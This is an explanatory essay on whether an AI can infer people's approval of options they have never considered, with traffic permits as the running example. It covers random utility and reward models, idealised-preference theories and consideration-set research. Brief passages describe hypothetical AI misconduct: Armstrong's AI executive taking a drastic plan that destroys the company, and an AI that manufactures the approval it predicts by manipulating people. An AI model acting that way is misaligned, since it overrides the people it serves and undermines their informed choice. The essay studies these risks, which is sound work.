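# Inferring whether people would endorse options they have never imagined

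## What is the problem, and what does one need to know to follow it?

An AI system that plans on behalf of other people needs to estimate whether they would approve of the plan. The usual evidence is their past behaviour, such as how they voted, what they bought, or which of two answers they rated higher. None of that evidence directly covers a novel option, meaning one that the people concerned have never considered and that does not appear in any data on their choices or ratings. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have worked on parts of the question of how far an AI can still infer people's endorsement, meaning their approval of the option. There is also disagreement about which kind of approval should count, a first reaction or a judgement after some thought.

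A town asks an AI how to cut its traffic. Residents have argued for years about wider roads and more buses, and the town has their votes, letters and survey answers on both. The AI proposes tradable permits for driving at peak hours. The town would decide how many cars its roads can carry in the morning and hand out that many permits for free. Residents who can cycle to work or start at ten could then sell their permits to those who have to drive at eight and have run out. The problem is to infer whether residents would endorse this scheme when none of them has heard of anything like it.

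Transport researchers have written about this kind of scheme since the 1990s, and *Assessing the impacts of tradable credit schemes through agent-based simulation* (Liu, Argyros and colleagues, 2025) models a version in some detail. In that version, a regulator gives every traveller credits at a steady rate through the day, the credits expire so that nobody can hoard them, and the credit price goes up the day after travellers have bought more credits than they sold. The appeal is political as much as economic, because drivers tend to see a congestion charge as a tax, whereas under this scheme the money can stay among the travellers.

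Krabbenborg, Mouter and colleagues (2020) ran something close to the town's experiment in *Exploring public perceptions of tradable credits for congestion management in urban areas*. The researchers showed 36 residents of the Delft region animated clips about an imaginary city whose bridge jams every morning. The clips offered two remedies. One was a peak-hour charge, which the Dutch public already knew about from the media. The other was tradable credits for 85% of current peak trips, which the researchers describe as a "novel and complex concept" outside the participants' experience.

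The credits seemed likely to win support. People who oppose road charges often distrust what the government will do with the money, and the credits give it none. Earlier studies had also found that most people prefer tradable carbon permits to an equivalent carbon tax. Yet most of the Delft participants preferred the charge, and only two supported the credits while opposing the charge. They worried about unfairness, hassle, and speculators buying up credits the way touts buy up concert tickets. Only one participant mentioned as an advantage that the money stays in the system. We can't predict how a whole town would vote from 36 people, three quarters of them with a university degree, but their answers show that a sensible inference from people's known complaints to their view of an unfamiliar plan can be wrong.

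### Rejected, overlooked and unimaginable options

An option can be missing from a town's plans for quite different reasons, and an AI should draw different conclusions from them.

Suppose the town voted on a peak-hour charge some years ago and turned it down. The result may be out of date, and perhaps residents objected to the price rather than the idea of a charge, but it is direct evidence about an option they considered and rejected.

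Now suppose that staggering school opening times would take many cars off the road at eight o'clock, but nobody has ever suggested it. People weigh only a few of the options open to them, a shortlist that researchers call the consideration set, and this option was never on it. The town therefore has no votes or letters about it. But every resident knows what a school is and when it opens, so the AI could describe the option in a sentence, and residents could reply in terms they already use.

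The hardest case is an option that people lack the concepts to imagine. For example, nobody in 1850 could have held a view on who should control the genetic data from a saliva sample, because nobody had the idea of a gene or a database. Anyone asking for their opinion would first have to teach them these concepts, and the teacher's choice of words and comparisons might well shape the answer.

The permits fall somewhere between options residents have overlooked and options they could not have imagined. Residents know about parking permits and resold tickets, so parts of the idea are familiar. A price that floats under a fixed cap seems harder to grasp, since several people in the Delft groups seem to have missed that the cap would hold even if demand for driving grew. Where the permits fall also varies from person to person, and a transport economist who lives in the town has known about tradable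 permits for years.

An AI that searches the town's records for opinions on overlooked or unimaginable options will find none, which is compatible with any opinion residents would have. A resident who would love the permits and one who would hate them have left the same record, such as a vote for buses over roads. The lack of a petition for permits also means little, since someone would have to think of permits before petitioning for them. But if nobody petitions to bring back the rejected charge, that is probably some evidence of what residents think of it.

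*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the mathematical theory of voting assumes a short list of alternatives drawn up in advance. It gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which it describes as a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not pick anything in between, even though an intermediate option might have had far more support. A process that can come up with new alternatives along the way has to extrapolate people's preferences to options they haven't been asked about.

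### The random utility model

The standard tool for getting from choices to values is the random utility model. It assigns each option a fixed value to the person, called its utility, and adds a random amount that varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option has the highest total. So people tend to choose what is best for them, with some randomness. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, the model takes a very simple form if the random amounts are independent of one another and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write essentially the same rule with an extra parameter, β:

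$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{\exp(\beta u(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta u(b))}$$

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option b on the menu, including a itself. The parameter β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that choice is completely random when β is zero, and as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option.

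If a resident has a utility of 2 for more buses and 1 for wider roads, and β is 1, the probability that they vote for buses is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)). That is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The probability would be 95% if β were 3 and 50% if β were 0.

Analysts usually work backwards from votes to utilities. If 73 out of 100 votes go to buses and β is 1, they infer that buses are worth about one unit more than roads. They can learn only this difference, because utilities of 12 and 11 would produce the same votes as 2 and 1. As Zeng and colleagues note, the data therefore determine a unique set of values only once somebody fixes the value of one reference option.

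If permits are added to the menu of buses and roads and their utility is 3, they would win 67% of the votes. If their utility is −1, they would win less than 4%. The analyst cannot tell from the old votes which case is true, because residents chose only between buses and roads, so the utility of permits does not appear in the fraction. Another thousand votes on buses and roads would not help. To estimate the utility of permits, the analyst has to add an assumption that ties their value to the value of things people have chosen between, such as minutes saved or money spent.

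The denominator is also hard to determine, because the analyst has to know the menu of options people were considering. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation of learning values from observed choices, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a guess about an unobserved menu may be wrong and lead to worse inferences. If an AI wrongly assumed the residents had been considering permits all along, it would interpret a hundred votes with none for permits as strong opposition to them.

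Several fields use the same rule under different names. Economists use it to forecast demand. Daniel McFadden, who developed it for travel choices, recalled in Access Magazine in 2002 how his team tested it on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Using surveys taken before the opening, they forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons" because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how much they would still use buses. BART was also a new service of a familiar kind, since everyone surveyed already knew what a train was.

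Researchers in robotics and AI use the rule for reward inference, which means working out what a person wants from what they do. Jeon and colleagues show how widely it applies. For example, if someone switches a robot off, the robot can treat this as a choice between switching it off and letting it carry on, and infer that the person placed a low value on whatever it was about to do.

### Reward models

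The rule's most widespread use today is probably in training chatbots. Developers use human judgements to train a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs. Each judgement usually compares two outputs. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A human rater marks the polite answer as better.

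The reward model gives each answer a number, and the two-option version of the formula turns the difference between the numbers into a probability that a rater prefers the polite one. Training then adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. After training it on many thousands of such pairs, the developers can use the model to score answers no human has rated, and they use these scores to train the chatbot.

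A reward model predicts how a particular group of people would judge responses, and it is fitted to the sorts of comparison those people were shown. As *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines it, a higher score for one response implies that it is more likely to be preferred "by raters that generated the preference data."

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. If the town trained a reward model on residents' ratings of road and bus plans, a plan for another bus lane would be well within the distribution, but the permit plan would be outside it. The model would still score the permit plan, and the town might not be able to tell from the score alone that the model was extrapolating. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes a similar danger for programs that learn from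 a fixed log of past decisions. Such a program can assign high values to out-of-distribution inputs "without any corrective signal", because the log contains no outcome that would prove those values wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that many reward models still do not generalise reliably to out-of-distribution inputs.

### Why endorsement is harder to check than a proof

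Economists thought of tradable permits, so in the town's case the AI is only passing on an idea. But AI systems also find solutions that people had missed. One case, from October 2026, concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. Given a long list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, the problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, which is more than a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Faster methods than trying them all already existed, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method must take exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that at least one method does not.

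Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential of that kind. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input.

The result didn't depend on whether a human had imagined the algorithm. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step, so even a mathematician who finds the argument bewildering can rely on the conclusion. The town could similarly check part of the permit plan by simulating the traffic, or by running the scheme for a month and counting the cars.

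No procedure can establish whether the residents would endorse the plan without relying on their own judgement, and that judgement can change while someone is measuring it. In the Delft sessions, which lasted about 100 minutes, attitudes to the credits became more negative as the discussions went on. An AI predicting those participants' view of the credits would have needed to know which point in the discussion its prediction was for.

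## What would it mean to endorse something one has never imagined?

An AI that tries to predict whether residents would endorse the permits must first decide which response to predict. It could predict their reaction when they first hear of the plan, their informed endorsement (their approval after understanding the plan and thinking it over), or how they would feel after living with permits for a year. It could also predict whether they would accept the reasons for the plan and the way the town adopted it, even if they disliked the permits themselves.

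These can differ within one person. A hypothetical resident, Ruth, is a home-care nurse who has to drive to her first patient at eight. When a neighbour tells her about the permits, she opposes them because they sound like rationing. After a few evenings studying the details, she works out that she would need to buy about one permit a week and that her drive would be 15 minutes shorter, so she votes for the scheme. A year later she wants it repealed. Her sums were right, but she hadn't foreseen how much she would resent checking a price every night before bed. Still, she doesn't think the town has wronged her. It held a vote, explained why the roads needed a cap and gave care workers extra permits, so she goes on paying while she campaigns for repeal.

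An AI that predicted Ruth would endorse the permits would be right about her informed vote and her acceptance of the procedure, but wrong about her first reaction and her view a year later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and argues that it is unclear which layer an AI should treat as authoritative.

Ruth's first reaction is the easiest to check, since somebody can tell her about the plan and ask. Psychologists have evidence that people often form a preference while answering the question, so her reaction may depend on the wording, the messenger and the moment, and there is a definite reaction to infer only once those are fixed.

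Her approval after a year is also a matter of fact, but nobody can observe it until the town has run the scheme, and by then the scheme may have changed what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If residents would get used to either permits or a peak-hour charge, their later approval doesn't show which the town should choose. An AI that aimed only at later approval could also do well by picking whatever people adapt to most easily. *Constructive Alignment* raises a similar objection to any standard based on satisfying expressed preferences, which cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

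### Asking a better-informed self

Informed endorsement looks more promising, and philosophers have long had theories about it. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, a pseudonymous co-author, trace these theories in a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. They begin with someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Giving them what they want would not help them, so perhaps what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed. But someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, and a fully informed version of them would not want to, because it would already know the times. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the ordinary person to do.

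In a well-known version from 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action, on which people have most reason to do what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of themselves would do or would advise them to do.

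Railton's test requires far more information than Ruth's few evenings of arithmetic provide. A Ruth with full and vivid information would know what the nightly price check feels like, and would take it into account. So Railton's informed endorsement already reflects much of what the real Ruth could learn only by living with the scheme.

If Railton is right, an AI has something to infer even if Ruth never does any of this thinking. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton takes this kind of value to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. An AI could be right or wrong about these facts, much as it could be about the effect of a drug Ruth has never taken.

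*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned the idea into a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A would not help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen B. He also wanted the box with the diamond, rather than box A as such, and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Regret afterwards and informed choice beforehand both favour box B in Fred's case, but the two tests give different answers for Ruth unless her information beforehand includes what a year of permits is like.

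For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise has the AI do what people would want only to the extent that most of them, after this extrapolation, would predictably want the same things.

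Yudkowsky also names three ways in which an extrapolation can become doubtful:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The person's extrapolated wish might go one way or another, depending on chance or on things nobody can compute.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one and would complain if they didn't. A town that would hate the permits while it had them and miss them once they were gone would be muddled in this sense.
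- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Distance matters most for novel options. A wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, which may well be true of staggered school hours. It is at medium distance if the person would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, which may be true of the permits for many residents. It is at long distance if the person finds it incomprehensible. If someone from 1850 learned enough to judge a genetic database, their judgment might be a poor guide to what they had cared about before.

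Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a superintelligent machine, which he thinks calls for different precautions. But the town's AI should not be exempt unless it can be shown to extrapolate better than a friend would.

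### Objections to the informed self

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel calls this whole approach "unworkable". Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out four of Sobel's objections and apply them to Yudkowsky's proposal.

The simplest is that there are too many informed selves. Ruth's outlook changes as she ages, so an informed Ruth at 35 may care about the drive to work, while an informed Ruth at 75 cares about a quiet street. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their concerns against each other.

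Two more objections rest on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. If so, the informed self would have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that suddenly remembering a life is enough like living it to support a fair judgement. The process might also drive the person mad. Finally, an informed self that had known a perfect existence might decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury by comparison with life before.

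Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply with a model in which an AI simulates many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and lets them vote and trade with one another. This gives the AI a way to combine their views without anyone having to live every life and forget it. They concede that the "better off dead" objection still has force. The result also depends on which versions get to vote, because if most paths led to madness, most versions selected at random would be mad.

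They also point out that Railton was trying to say what a person's good *is*, so a theory like his has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI only needs a reasonably accurate method for finding out what is good for people. This seems a fair defence against the stranger cases. A year of permits wouldn't stop Ruth from judging a year of peak-hour charges, so Sobel's worry about amnesia hardly matters for traffic policy. It would matter more for a plan that changed how people raise their children or how long they live.

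A commenter on the post describes the method more mechanically. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates what the person values from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. For the person with the glass, the new run produces a request for water. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting consistent advice from it isn't trivial. In the permit case, separating values from beliefs is hard, because Ruth's dislike of "rationing" may be a belief about who will lose out, something she values, or a mixture of the two that she has never had to separate.

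Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. Even if there is just one informed Ruth, and she is sane, why should the actual Ruth care what she thinks? According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) describes another part of the argument. Full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, but those motivations can conflict with people's ideals about what kind of person to be. Ruth might be glad to sell spare permits at a high price but also want to be someone who doesn't profit from a neighbour's need to get to work.

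Beaulieu replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivations. That helps if Ruth already has the ideal, but it is less clear how to treat an ideal she would acquire only by becoming informed. Railton accepted that there must be some connection, and warned against an "intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good. This suggests that if an AI can't explain to Ruth, in terms she could come to accept, why her informed self approves of a plan, she has little reason to treat that approval as her own.

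### Reflection can end in different places

The answers all of these theories give depend on how somebody runs the reflection, which may be their most serious difficulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that different people may refine and extend their values in different ways, even on reflection. One person might also do so differently after learning the same things in a different order.

Suppose Ruth first reads an economist who explains how a price moves scarce road space to the most urgent trips, then meets a cleaner who sells her permits because she needs the money and walks an hour to work. Ruth may see the cleaner's hardship as a sad side effect of a sensible scheme, and ask the town to help her in some other way. If Ruth meets the cleaner first, she may read the economist as making excuses. She learns the same facts in either order, but she votes differently.

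It is also hard to say which influences count as reflection. A novel might contain no falsehoods or bad logic and still reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may call it brainwashing, while its readers say it helped them understand what matters. If a speaker convinces someone that two plus two is five, we can check the sum and see the mistake. But on these theories, correct values are whatever the right reflection produces, so we have no separate answer to check the readers' new values against.

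If an idealiser wants one correct procedure for everybody, full information is the obvious candidate, but information alone doesn't tell Ruth how many saved minutes are worth an evening's irritation. Adding empathy or calm to the procedure requires a value judgement, such as that calm people judge better than angry ones. Someone with all the relevant information would also need a mind so much larger than a human one that Ruth might find its wishes incomprehensible.

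The idealiser could instead let Ruth choose how she wants to reflect. Like most people, she probably has no settled view about this, and she could choose badly. She might, for example, want to stop inquiring early and keep a comfortable falsehood. It would be circular to reply that she wouldn't choose this if she had reflected properly, because we don't yet know what reflecting properly is. Requiring people to endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't help, because a thorough brainwashing would meet that requirement.

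One reply from idealisers is that Ruth might reach the same view whatever she read first, provided that she reflected for long enough and met the best arguments on each side. Nobody knows whether this is true in general. An AI could look for evidence in a particular case by simulating the reflection in several ways and comparing the results, although agreement would mean little if all the simulations shared the same mistake.

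Another reply is that partial agreement is often enough. Ruth's possible informed selves may disagree about permits while all of them reject a plan to confiscate every car in town. Yudkowsky builds a similar idea into the proposal by requiring much more certainty before the AI does something positive than before it prevents something. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

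An idealiser can also give up the claim that informed selves have the final word and treat them as advisers. Their disagreement then matters less, since advisers often disagree, and Ruth has to decide whom to listen to. I find this the most convincing reply, but it changes the AI's job. If the AI predicts that most informed versions of Ruth would favour permits, it can tell her so before she votes, but it can't substitute the prediction for her vote.

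If every reasonable way of informing Ruth would lead her to say yes, then "she would endorse it" is true in a fairly strong sense. If different ways would lead her to different answers, the AI can still be right about what she would say after each one, but "would she endorse it?" has no answer until somebody specifies which one they mean.

### When the concepts stop fitting

Ruth at least knows what a permit, a price and a traffic jam are, but Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case where the concepts people judge with start to fail. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise its stock value, using examples of good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI moves the company into making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which work as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes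 at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that happens next. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them great prestige, listen well and are excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

The plan is an example of what Armstrong calls "model splintering". The AI's training treated a higher share price and a benefit to shareholders as the same thing, but under the plan the price falls to zero while the shareholders get bears that they value. This is surprising, but in principle someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the value of the lost shares.

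Whether it is moral to make the bears is a harder question. Most people have no settled view on semi-sentient toys, so they compare them to things like pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue. Armstrong wants more thought and more information, and could come down on either side. A person's answer may depend heavily on which analogies come to mind first and on how they hear about the case. The Delft participants who compared traders in credits to ticket touts did something similar on a smaller scale. Someone who thought first of fishing quotas might have worried less about speculators and more about who got the original allocation.

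Armstrong still thinks some judgements about strange cases are better than others, and that people tend not to make disastrously stupid ones. People rarely decide, for example, that the moral way to raise a share price is to hack the stock ticker. An AI that plans far outside human experience would need to learn to extend moral values in a similar way.

In a 2026 essay on AI alignment, Carlsmith asks whether there is a correct way to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers test a concept against unusual cases, then adjust their intuitions, their principles or both until they fit together. Carlsmith compares this to generalising out of distribution, with familiar cases as the training data. Different ways of extending the same moral concepts may lead to different verdicts on, for example, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. It is possible that none of these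 ways is objectively correct, and that people care about one of them because it is theirs.

If so, a very capable AI could reason without error and still reach conclusions that humans wouldn't endorse. We might expect any intelligent species to end up with similar methods in science or mathematics, but ethics may depend on a contingently human way of doing philosophy, which an AI would have to pick up as people pick up a culture. It would also be hard to check whether the AI had succeeded. We can grade a forecast when the date arrives, but we get no such feedback in ethics, and even a later consensus among humans could be mistaken.

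Carlsmith limits this claim. An AI does not need to extend every concept exactly as humans do, and it can often ask when it is unsure. Many mistakes are survivable, and it doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people. A very advanced AI would probably know how humans would extend their concepts, so Carlsmith worries more about whether it would be disposed to extend them the same way. Manipulation is one of the urgent cases. An AI that explains permits to Ruth has to distinguish informing her from steering her, even when the methods of persuasion are ones no human has used before. If it gets this distinction wrong, it could cause the approval it was supposed to predict.

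On this view, whether people would endorse the teddy bears is a question about how they would extend their concepts. There is an answer to infer only to the extent that their habits of reasoning determine one, and for some options they may not. Carlsmith adds that humans may also differ in these habits, so an AI still has to know whose way of reasoning it is following.

### Standards in place of preferences

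*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that even informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew more and thought harder, are the wrong target for an AI. The paper accepts them as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But they give no guidance when people's values change through drift, deliberate choice or an oppressive environment, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. The paper argues that people build preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so an AI should use preferences as evidence of these rather than as its target.

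They propose that an AI serving one person should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about the person's values and avoids carrying preferences from one context to another without good reason. It recognises that some options are hard to compare, and it helps the person make an informed choice rather than choosing the "best" life for them. By this standard, an assistant that doesn't know whether Ruth would endorse the permits could still serve her well by finding out what she would need to know and telling her.

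When an AI's actions affect many people, the four want it to follow standards that those people have negotiated and that it can justify to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Their example is a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, but a policy could still give copyright holders a veto out of respect for their claim to their own work. The permit plan would then be judged by whether anyone has a complaint the town can't answer, rather than by how many residents like it. A care worker who has to drive at eight and can't afford extra permits may have such a complaint, even if 80% of residents are in favour. The town could answer it by giving care workers more permits, as it did in Ruth's case.

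This helps with novel options because residents can agree in advance that no scheme may price people out of a journey to work they can't avoid, and the rule then applies to plans nobody has thought of yet. People can also probably agree on a few such rules more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome. An AI can check the record to see whether the residents adopted the rule, which is more reliable than guessing how Ruth will feel in the future.

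But the record may not settle how the rule applies. Residents who wrote it with bus fares and road charges in mind may not have decided whether a journey is "unavoidable" if someone could make it an hour earlier on a cheaper permit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not actually agreed, an AI could follow the norms they would agree to if they bargained. The AI would then have to predict what people would accept in a negotiation that never took place, about a plan they have never considered. This prediction can go wrong in the same ways as a prediction of informed endorsement, because the negotiation's outcome may depend on who speaks first and which comparisons they use. Holding an actual negotiation avoids the need for a prediction, but it takes time, and the residents have to hear about the plan first.

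## What do past choices say about options that were never considered?

Whichever of Ruth's responses the AI tries to predict, most of its evidence will be choices people made before anyone mentioned permits. The AI can learn about an option from a choice only if the person had that option in mind at the time. Since the late 1960s, marketing researchers have measured how many of the available products people consider, and they have found that people ignore most of them.

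### How few options people weigh

*An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) lists the size of the consideration set, the group of brands a shopper considers buying, for dozens of products. The number of brands on sale ranged from 6 to 47, and shoppers typically considered between two and eight. For example, more than 30 shampoos were on the market, and the median shopper considered four. In a database of market studies, most with 300 to 600 participants, the average was 2.2 brands of air freshener, 4.0 of coffee and 6.9 of beer. These figures are rough because researchers defined the set differently, and some counted the brands a household bought in a year or two. Published figures for beer alone range from 2.6 to 7.0.

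The shortlist also accounts for much of what people end up buying. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite a 1978 analysis in which Hauser divided up the uncertainty that a model of brand choice could explain. Knowing which brands each person considered accounted for 78% of it, and adding measurements of how much each person preferred one brand to another accounted for the other 22%.

An example from the deodorant market makes this less surprising. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) describes a market with 32 deodorants, of which the average consumer considers four. If all 32 were equally likely, it would take five yes-or-no questions to find out which one somebody buys, but only two if we already knew the person's four. Knowing the shortlist therefore removes three fifths of the uncertainty before anyone measures a preference. Still,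 the 78% comes from one model, and it doesn't mean that preferences hardly matter, because people leave some brands off the shortlist when they dislike them.

People may also leave off options they would enjoy, and Hauser and Wernerfelt argue that this can be sensible. In their model, the value of each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the best option on their list each time. Someone with n options on the list should add another if

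$$E[\max(u_1,\dots,u_{n+1})] - E[\max(u_1,\dots,u_n)] > d_{n+1}$$

Here E is the average over occasions, u₁ is the value of the first option on a given occasion, and d is the effort of weighing the extra option every time. The left-hand side is how much better the person's best option becomes, on average, when one more option is added to the list.

One example is retsina, a Greek wine with a taste of resin. Suppose it is the best bottle in the cellar on one evening in 20, when there is Greek food, and beats the next best by 10 units on that evening. It then adds half a unit per evening on average, so it belongs on the list of wines to consider if considering it takes less than half a unit of effort per evening. But a wine that comes a close second every evening adds nothing, however good it is. The drinker also has to find out what a wine is like before deciding whether to list it. In the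 model, they do so only if they expect enough benefit from it, and someone who has never heard of a wine expects no benefit from it.

The same reasoning implies that a product that enters a market late will sell less than an equally good one that entered first, because it has to improve on a list that people have already filled. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite estimates from 129 brands in 36 categories, adjusted for advertising and for how consumers perceived each brand. The second brand to enter a market got 71% of the first brand's share, the third got 58% and the sixth got 41%. Their model reproduces these figures almost exactly, although they chose some of its weights to fit. An analyst who put these shares into the random utility model, with β at 1, would conclude that people valued the sixth brand about 0.9 units less than the first, though much of that gap may come from the order of entry.

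Sometimes people notice an option but dismiss it without looking further. In 2008, Buick tied with Lexus at the top of a survey of car dependability, yet about half of American consumers rejected cars from its parent company, General Motors, without evaluating them. Hauser and colleagues also describe a study in which people sorted descriptions of cars into those they would and would not consider. In that study, 87% took less than eight seconds per car, and 76% used a simple rule, such as ruling out every car that lacked a certain feature. From a rejection like this, an AI can learn something about how a person views the brand or feature, but very little about what they would think of the car if they evaluated it.

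Residents might dismiss permits just as quickly if the word reminds them of parking fines. But the review suggests that people are less likely to rely on such shortcuts with "really new products with really new features", so residents might spend longer considering the permits than they would another bus lane.

Inattention can also lead people to choose against their own preferences. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online. Participants had to solve a small mental task to understand each option, and the researchers varied its difficulty. They estimate that inattention led 24% of people to choose a worse option when the task was hardest, 17% when it was of medium difficulty and 4% when it was easiest. A model in which preferences stayed the same and only attention changed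 fitted the data at all three levels. The standard random utility model, which assumes that people consider every option, could not account for all the choices with one set of preferences. An AI using that model would have concluded that people's preferences changed with the difficulty of the task.

### When a learner assumes the wrong menu

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot learns from someone's choices but is wrong about which options they were choosing among. In the opening example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper considered both, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

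Suppose the robot starts with even odds on two kinds of shopper: one who values packaging and gets one unit more from the flashy pack, and one who values peanuts and gets one unit more from the dull pack. With β at 1, the first would buy the flashy pack 73% of the time if they saw both packs, and the second would buy it 27% of the time. After one flashy purchase, the robot is 73% confident that this shopper values packaging. Each further flashy purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so after five in total they are about 148 to 1.

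If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper would have bought it every time. The purchases then provide no evidence about the shopper's attitude to packaging, and the correct belief stays at 50%.

| What the robot assumes | Belief after one purchase | Belief after five purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper weighed both packs | 73% | 99.3% |
| The shopper saw only the flashy pack | 50% | 50% |
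| Even odds on the two cases above | 58% | 55% |

The last row is for a robot that doesn't know whether the shopper always sees both packs or always sees one. Its belief rises after the first purchase and then drifts back towards 50%. Five identical purchases are a little surprising from someone choosing between both packs, so by then the robot puts the chance that the shopper ever saw the dull one at only about 10%. A little doubt about which packs the shopper sees is enough to stop the robot from becoming confident in something false.

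Freedman and colleagues classify the possible mistakes by where the best option appears and how the two menus differ. The best option may be on the person's real menu (A) or only on the menu the robot imagines (B). The robot's menu may leave out options the person had (1), include options the person never had (2), or do both (3). B1 cannot occur, because a menu that only leaves options out contains nothing the person lacked.

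They tested each class in simulation on four 20-by-20 grids. The robot starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and some squares contain lava. A simulated person demonstrates the best route on their menu. The robot infers from this how much the person minds lava and each extra step, then plans its own route. The researchers ran 24 trials per class and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's route was, by the person's true values, than the one it would have planned if it had known the real menu.

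| Class | Where the best option was | The robot's assumed menu | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On the person's menu | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | On the person's menu | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | On the person's menu | Wrong in both directions | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the robot's menu | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only on the robot's menu | Wrong in both directions | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the typical mistake didn't change the robot's route. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident in something that happens to be true. Swapping the robot's menu with the person's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa, and reverses the effect, so the harm and the benefit cancel out across both classes.

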